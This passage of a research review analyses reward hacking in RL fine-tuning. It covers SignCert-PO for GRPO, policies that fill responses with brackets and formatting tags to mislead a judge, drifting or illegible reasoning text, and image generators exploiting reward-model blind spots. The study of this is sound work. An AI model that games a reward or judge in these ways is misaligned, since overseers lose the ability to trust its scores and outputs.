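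Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look at each response separately. A small error in the reward model can put a response on the wrong side of the group's mean, and GRPO then changes its probability in the wrong direction. The reward model turns each response into a vector of features h and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If A is the response's score minus the group's mean score, and h̄ is the group's average feature vector, the smallest change to the weights that could reverse the sign of A is

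Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The paper's method, SignCert-PO, multiplies A by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of error to guard against. Suppose two responses both score 0.6 above the mean, one at a distance of 2 from the average features and the other at a distance of 6. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. With ε = 0.15, the first response's A is halved. The second's is multiplied by −0.5, so training makes that response less probable despite its high score. A response with unusual features must therefore score further above the mean before training makes it more probable.

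On Reddit summaries with the same Pythia model size, SignCert-PO reached a win rate of 60.0%, against 21.0% for ordinary GRPO with the same KL penalty. The reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO but fell toward 50%, no better than guessing, under GRPO. GRPO's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats, below SignCert-PO's final gold reward, so stopping GRPO early would not have closed the gap. The benefit was smaller for most larger models, and one Qwen model did slightly worse with SignCert-PO than with GRPO. Ono and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the gold reward, which developers usually don't have.

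The gold reward collapsed under both methods when the KL penalty was cut from 0.01 to 0.001. SignCert-PO made a moderate KL penalty more effective but could not replace it. Ackermann and colleagues replaced it with a gradient penalty, but they warn that this could favor flat regions where the reward model is consistently wrong. A reward model that generally prefers long answers might have such a region, since small changes in wording would barely affect the score.

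Ordinary GRPO, SignCert-PO and the gradient penalty all train the policy on sampled discrete text, without giving it the reward model's input gradient. But their results differ widely, so sampling alone fails to prevent a lot of exploitation that other changes to training can prevent.

### Longer training from a pretrained model

Practical RLHF never starts from gibberish, which is a good reason to doubt that TOMPA is relevant to short runs. Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary overoptimized policy still wrote mostly good responses after 150 steps, three times the number that gave the best results.

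The reply weakens as training continues without a KL penalty and the policy moves further from its start. The policy with 1.9% accuracy in the table started as an ordinary instruction-following model. In the unpenalized runs with a judge, Ackermann and colleagues saw responses fill with excessive brackets and new formatting tags that misled the judge. These runs used an unscrambled vocabulary, and the policies received only scores. However, training without a penalty does not always end in strange text, since accuracy nearly doubled with the program check.

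Reasoning models offer less direct evidence. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that often rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning text before it can change freely. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words and nonsensical phrases into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers, and that Claude models were more legible. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5's reasoning text was somewhat denser and contained more jargon than that of earlier models. Neither finding demonstrates exploitation, since text can drift when no reward depends on its wording, but they suggest that starting from a pretrained model does not keep text ordinary indefinitely.

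Some commenters on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a 2026 LessWrong post, think long reinforcement learning makes reasoning drift from ordinary language unless developers act to prevent it, and cite OpenAI's o3. Others reply that many models with as much training reason in nearly normal English, and that the examples a model learns from before reinforcement learning largely set its style. DeepSeek trained R1, but not R1-Zero, on readable examples before reinforcement learning, yet the illegibility study rated them almost equally hard to read, with R1 at 4.30 and R1-Zero at 4.59. One commenter doubts R1's rating because they usually found its reasoning clear. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained the reasoning text itself to be readable, so comparisons between companies' models are hard to interpret.

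## Evidence from image generators trained both ways

Since 2023, researchers have trained image generators both with and without a reward model's gradient. Most of these generators produce continuous outputs, so researchers can compare the two methods to test whether withholding the gradient protects a reward model from exploitation even without discrete sampling.

### How one generator allows both methods

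A diffusion model starts from pure noise and produces a slightly cleaner image at each step, often for about 50 steps. Every intermediate image is an array of real numbers, and a small change to the network's parameters changes the final image slightly. The chain rule can therefore be used to compute gradients of the reward model's score with respect to the parameters, by working back through the image and the denoising steps. DRaFT trains generators this way. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, also describes variants that backpropagate through only part of the denoising process, because a full backward pass needs a lot of memory. The paper presents ReFL as a closely related method.

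Score-function training needs probabilities, so DDPO adds a little random noise at every denoising step. If μ is the network's estimate of the next version and σ is the size of the noise, the log-probability of the version x that the software draws is

log p(x) = −‖x − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The update moves each μ toward the version drawn at that step if the finished image scores above average, and away from it if the image scores below average.

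Many newer generators use flow matching, in which the same starting noise always produces the same image. A policy gradient has nothing to reinforce in such a generator, because each step has only one possible result. Flow-GRPO solves this by adding noise to the steps and adjusting the calculation so that the noisy process matches the original on average (Liu, He and Li, 2026, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*). It then compares images made from the same prompt, as GRPO compares responses. Flow-GRPO raised accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which checks images for the objects, counts and colors in their prompts. More than 200 papers have followed since mid-2025, so training on scores alone is now common for image generators.

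Some of this work combines the two signals. A method called Euphonium steers each denoising step with a reward model's gradient and then updates the generator with GRPO. Liu and colleagues report that training on video converged 1.66 times as fast. This result fits the theory that, for continuous outputs, the gradient mainly reduces the number of samples training needs.

### Early comparisons on Stable Diffusion

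The first comparisons mostly measured speed, and they used generators that have since been replaced. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that DRaFT reached higher reward sooner than reinforcement learning. The rewards included an aesthetic score and a score from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. DRaFT was optimizing those same scores, so the result is not evidence about exploitation.

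Zhang and colleagues (2024), who proposed that access to reward gradients encourages hacking, also used measures that training had not optimized. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward, then scored its images with a separate aesthetic model. They also had people compare images for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison.

| Method | Uses the reward's gradient | ImageReward score (proxy) | Aesthetic score | Rank in human preference |
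|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | 0.17 | 5.78 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.29 | 5.85 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.82 | 5.65 | 3 |
| Score-function method | No | 0.85 | 5.92 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.44 | 5.82 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.34 | 5.88 | 5 |

The comparison with DRaFT is more informative than the one with ReFL because ReFL had optimized the proxy much further. DRaFT and the score-function method reached nearly the same proxy reward, but DRaFT's aesthetic score fell below the original model's, and people preferred the score-function method's images. We would expect this result if the gradient premise were true.

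However, to limit overoptimization, the score-function method also continued the generator's original training on ordinary images, which standard DRaFT does not do. Zhang and colleagues had filtered these images for high aesthetic scores, so the extra training could have kept the generated images natural and raised their aesthetic scores even if gradient access made no difference. DRaFT also used a much smaller batch because of its memory requirements.

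The rankings also do not cleanly separate methods that use the reward's gradient from those that do not. RAFT repeatedly trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images, without using the gradient. Its training diverged, and people ranked it below both gradient methods. Reward-weighted training, which uses images from the original model and gives more weight to those with high scores, came second, but it raised the proxy reward much less than DRaFT did.

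The score-function method also had side effects. When Zhang and colleagues used it to train an image generator on ImageReward alone, the people in its images became less varied in skin tone, and the measured imbalance across four skin-tone categories rose from 0.57 to 0.66.

The DRaFT paper had already reported problems with its method, which Hong and colleagues summarize as visual patterns specific to the reward and an occasional loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues describe a model in the same work that was trained on an aesthetic score and collapsed to very similar, high-scoring images. The DRaFT paper also presents images generated for the prompts "bear", "dog" and "mouse" as adversarial examples for the class "cat". Training through a gradient can therefore produce adversarial images when that is the goal, but this does not show how often it does so by accident.

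### The same reward with and without backpropagation

Tighkhorshid and colleagues made a closer comparison using ReDiF, which trains a student generator to match a slower teacher. They trained students with PPO and by direct backpropagation, keeping the reward, starting model and number of training examples the same. They ran this comparison with two rewards, one that measured similarity to the teacher's image with CLIP alone and one that averaged four similarity measures.

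They measured quality with FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. FID was not part of the reward, so it can serve as a gold reward. The students generated 64-by-64 images for ImageNet categories in 8 steps, or larger images for COCO captions in 5 steps. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of FID across random seeds.

| Images and reward | Before training | Direct backpropagation | PPO |
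|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, CLIP | 35.04 | 21.72 ± 1.33 | 18.84 ± 2.01 |
| ImageNet, four measures | 35.04 | 19.76 ± 0.24 | 18.60 ± 1.63 |
| COCO, CLIP | 31.45 | 31.82 ± 0.24 | 27.42 ± 0.84 |
| COCO, four measures | 31.45 | 29.56 ± 0.57 | 26.36 ± 0.78 |

PPO had the lower FID in all four cases. In the second row, the gap is smaller than the variation among PPO's runs. The COCO gaps are several times larger than the variation, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

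The two methods differed in more than gradient access. PPO sampled images with random noise at each step, while backpropagation used a deterministic process, and the noise alone could explain an advantage for PPO. The backward pass also covered only the last steps that fit in memory, so the earliest steps received no training signal. Backpropagation's learning rate was one third of PPO's on ImageNet but equal to it on COCO. An experiment that backpropagated through the full noisy process would isolate the effect of gradient access much better.

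It is also unclear whether the backpropagation runs exploited their rewards. With CLIP as the reward on COCO, the student finished slightly worse than it had started. It may have raised the reward by exploiting CLIP's errors, or it may have learned very little. The final rewards would help show which happened, but the published comparison gives only measures of image quality. All runs on a given dataset lasted the same number of epochs, so some backpropagation runs may have stopped before or after their best point.

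Two other changes, neither of which gave the generator access to the reward's gradient, affected quality at least as much on ImageNet. When Tighkhorshid and colleagues kept PPO and changed only the reward, average FID ranged from 18.6 to 33.1. Their method normally trains a small adapter added to the network. With a looser limit on each PPO update, FID was 20.0 when they trained the adapter but 29.8 when they trained the whole network, and the images from one of the two whole-network runs lost most of their diversity.

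### What longer training on scores produced

Tighkhorshid and colleagues continued one of the PPO runs on Stable Diffusion well past its normal length. Image quality held for a few epochs and then declined. By epoch 35, the images had structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize. At 16 sampled images per epoch, the student had received only about 560 scores by then. Training on scores alone can therefore produce harmful outputs quickly, at least when it starts from a capable generator and the reward has large blind spots.

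They attribute these artifacts to what the encoders leave out. An encoder turns an image with D values into a shorter list of d numbers. For any image, small changes in at least D − d independent directions barely change the encoder's output. A 64-by-64 color image has 12,288 values, so an encoder with 512 outputs would miss small changes in at least 11,776 directions. Once the student matches the teacher in the ways the encoder detects, further training can damage the image without the encoder detecting it.

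The reward's gradient is zero along those directions, so backpropagation would not correct the damage either. These blind spots differ from the steep, narrow errors that an input gradient reveals. Adding encoders helps only to the extent that their blind spots differ. Consistent with this account, overoptimization came later when the reward compared images pixel by pixel, and later on the small ImageNet images than on the larger Stable Diffusion ones.

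PPO can also exploit rewards that have no useful gradient. Another ReDiF experiment rewarded images for having smaller JPEG files. File size changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and direct backpropagation could not optimize it. PPO moved the images toward large, dark areas of nearly uniform color. The evidence is only a few example images, but they changed as expected, since a blank image compresses best.

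Liang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with larger generators. Training on human-preference models often led to recurring styles and colors. Hacking was typically more severe with rewards that a program checks, such as GenEval, and could appear very early. GenEval's checks are not differentiable, so some of the worst hacking in these experiments occurred when the reward had no gradient to give the generator.

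### Score-based methods at the same reward

The differences among score-based methods also make it hard to attribute DRaFT's problems to its gradient. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until each reached an aesthetic score of about 6, then compared the images on other measures. None of the seven methods trained the generator by backpropagating directly from the reward. The table shows three of the methods.

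| Method | Aesthetic score (proxy) | FID (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) | Unnaturalness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.51 | – | 30.3 | 4.1 |
| DDPO | 6.00 | 95.2 | 26.2 | 7.0 |
| DPOK | 5.96 | 63.3 | 28.2 | 4.8 |
| SGPO | 5.97 | 49.4 | 29.8 | 4.3 |

DDPO raised the aesthetic score by half a point but made the images considerably less diverse and natural. SGPO, the method Yan and colleagues propose, reached almost the same score with little loss of either quality. Across all seven methods, FID ranged from 49 to 101. If methods that don't use the reward's gradient can differ in FID by a factor of two at the same proxy reward, we can learn little about the gradient's effect by comparing one of them with DRaFT.

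SGPO modifies DDPO, which assigns the finished image's score to every denoising step, even though the early steps contain mostly noise and the late ones change only details. Yan and colleagues argue that this encourages shortcuts. SGPO uses the aesthetic score only for the middle steps. It rewards the early steps for moving away from the initial noise and the late steps for staying close to the original model's output.

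That last reward may explain part of SGPO's advantage. The comparison gives no FID for the original model, probably because Yan and colleagues measured distance from that model's images. If so, a method that rewards closeness to the original would score well almost by design. SGPO also did better on naturalness, which does not have this problem, but its quality began to decline slightly once the aesthetic score passed about 7.

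### What a KL penalty limits

In Liang and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty mainly changed how long hacking took to appear, and the form of the penalty helps explain why. When two denoising processes use the same amount of noise, the KL divergence of one step is

‖μ − μ₀‖² / (2σ²)

where μ₀ is the original model's estimate of the next version. The penalty depends only on the distance between the two estimates, not on whether the change makes the image more or less realistic. For example, take a generator that works directly on the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 color image. Shifting every value by a thousandth of σ costs about 0.4 nats in one step, whether the shift sharpens a face or adds a pattern that only the reward model detects.

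Yan and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. DPOK resembles DDPO but adds a KL penalty, and it reached nearly the same aesthetic score with a much lower FID. If the penalty only slowed training, the two should have had similar FIDs at the same score. But DPOK and DDPO differ in other ways, and a penalty for moving away from the original model would naturally lower FID, which here measures distance from that model's images. Liang and colleagues compared runs of their own method, which is a cleaner design, but they judged the hacking by eye. It is therefore still uncertain whether KL penalties reduce hacking at a given reward in image generators.

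### An image generator with discrete outputs

Janus-Pro can be used to test discrete sampling outside natural language. It generates an image by sampling tokens one at a time, and a separate network converts the finished sequence into pixels. After about 3,000 steps of training on reward scores alone, its images contained distorted, duplicated and fused objects, whichever reward was used.

It is less clear that training caused these faults. Hong and colleagues built a detector for them and found that its scores did not improve meaningfully during training under any of the original rewards. The generator may have kept faults it already had while improving in other ways. GPT-4o's realism ratings, from 0 to 1, are better evidence of harm because they include images from both sizes of Janus-Pro before training.

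| Reward | Realism, 1B model | Realism, 7B model | Realism, 7B model, with fault detector added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.36 | 0.55 | – |
| Preference model | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Object detector | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Both of these | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The smaller model became more realistic under every reward. The larger model started from a higher level and became less realistic when trained on the preference model or the object detector. Training on the preference model still raised the larger model's aesthetic rating from 0.55 to 0.65. With the 1B model, scores on several measures began to collapse soon after step 1,200 of training on the preference model, though this could have been a breakdown of training rather than exploitation.

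Adding the fault detector to the reward raised realism in every case. Hong and colleagues built the detector from only about 200 labeled images, by searching for the best instructions to give a vision-language model. The generator's outputs were as discrete as before, and it was still trained on scores alone, so the improvement came from correcting the reward.

Almost any sequence of discrete tokens decodes to a picture, but that picture may show a missing limb or two merged bodies, so discrete tokens do not by themselves keep images realistic. Likewise, a sequence of valid text tokens can still be nonsense.

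### Which results carry over to text

Experiments on text also show that rewards can be exploited without their gradients, but the speed of exploitation in images probably does not carry over to text. DDPO's noise changes an image only slightly, so each score is also informative about similar images, and a few hundred scores can be enough to find which changes raise the reward. A text response's score is a poorer guide to the scores of other responses, even those that differ by one word. Liu and colleagues also describe reward models for images as more susceptible to hacking, but they offer this as background, not as a measurement.

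The high-frequency noise in DRaFT's and ReFL's images has no close equivalent in text. The noise can build up from many tiny changes to pixels, but a policy that writes real tokens cannot change a token slightly. Relaxed training on blended tokens might produce something similar, but in straight-through training the reward model scores real text. The most visible sign of damage from gradient access in images is therefore a poor guide to how straight-through training would affect a language model.

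The straight-through gradient used for text is also biased, a problem that continuous images don't have. This bias could make a policy worse even if accurate reward gradients did no harm.

The results on KL penalties do not transfer directly either, because a language model's penalty is large for most gibberish, while an image generator's penalty is worse at separating natural images from strange ones.

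The score-based methods in Yan and colleagues' comparison varied so much at the same proxy reward that a single PPO run would be a weak baseline for straight-through training in the missing text experiment. A convincing test would include several score-based methods and check whether the straight-through policy falls outside their range.
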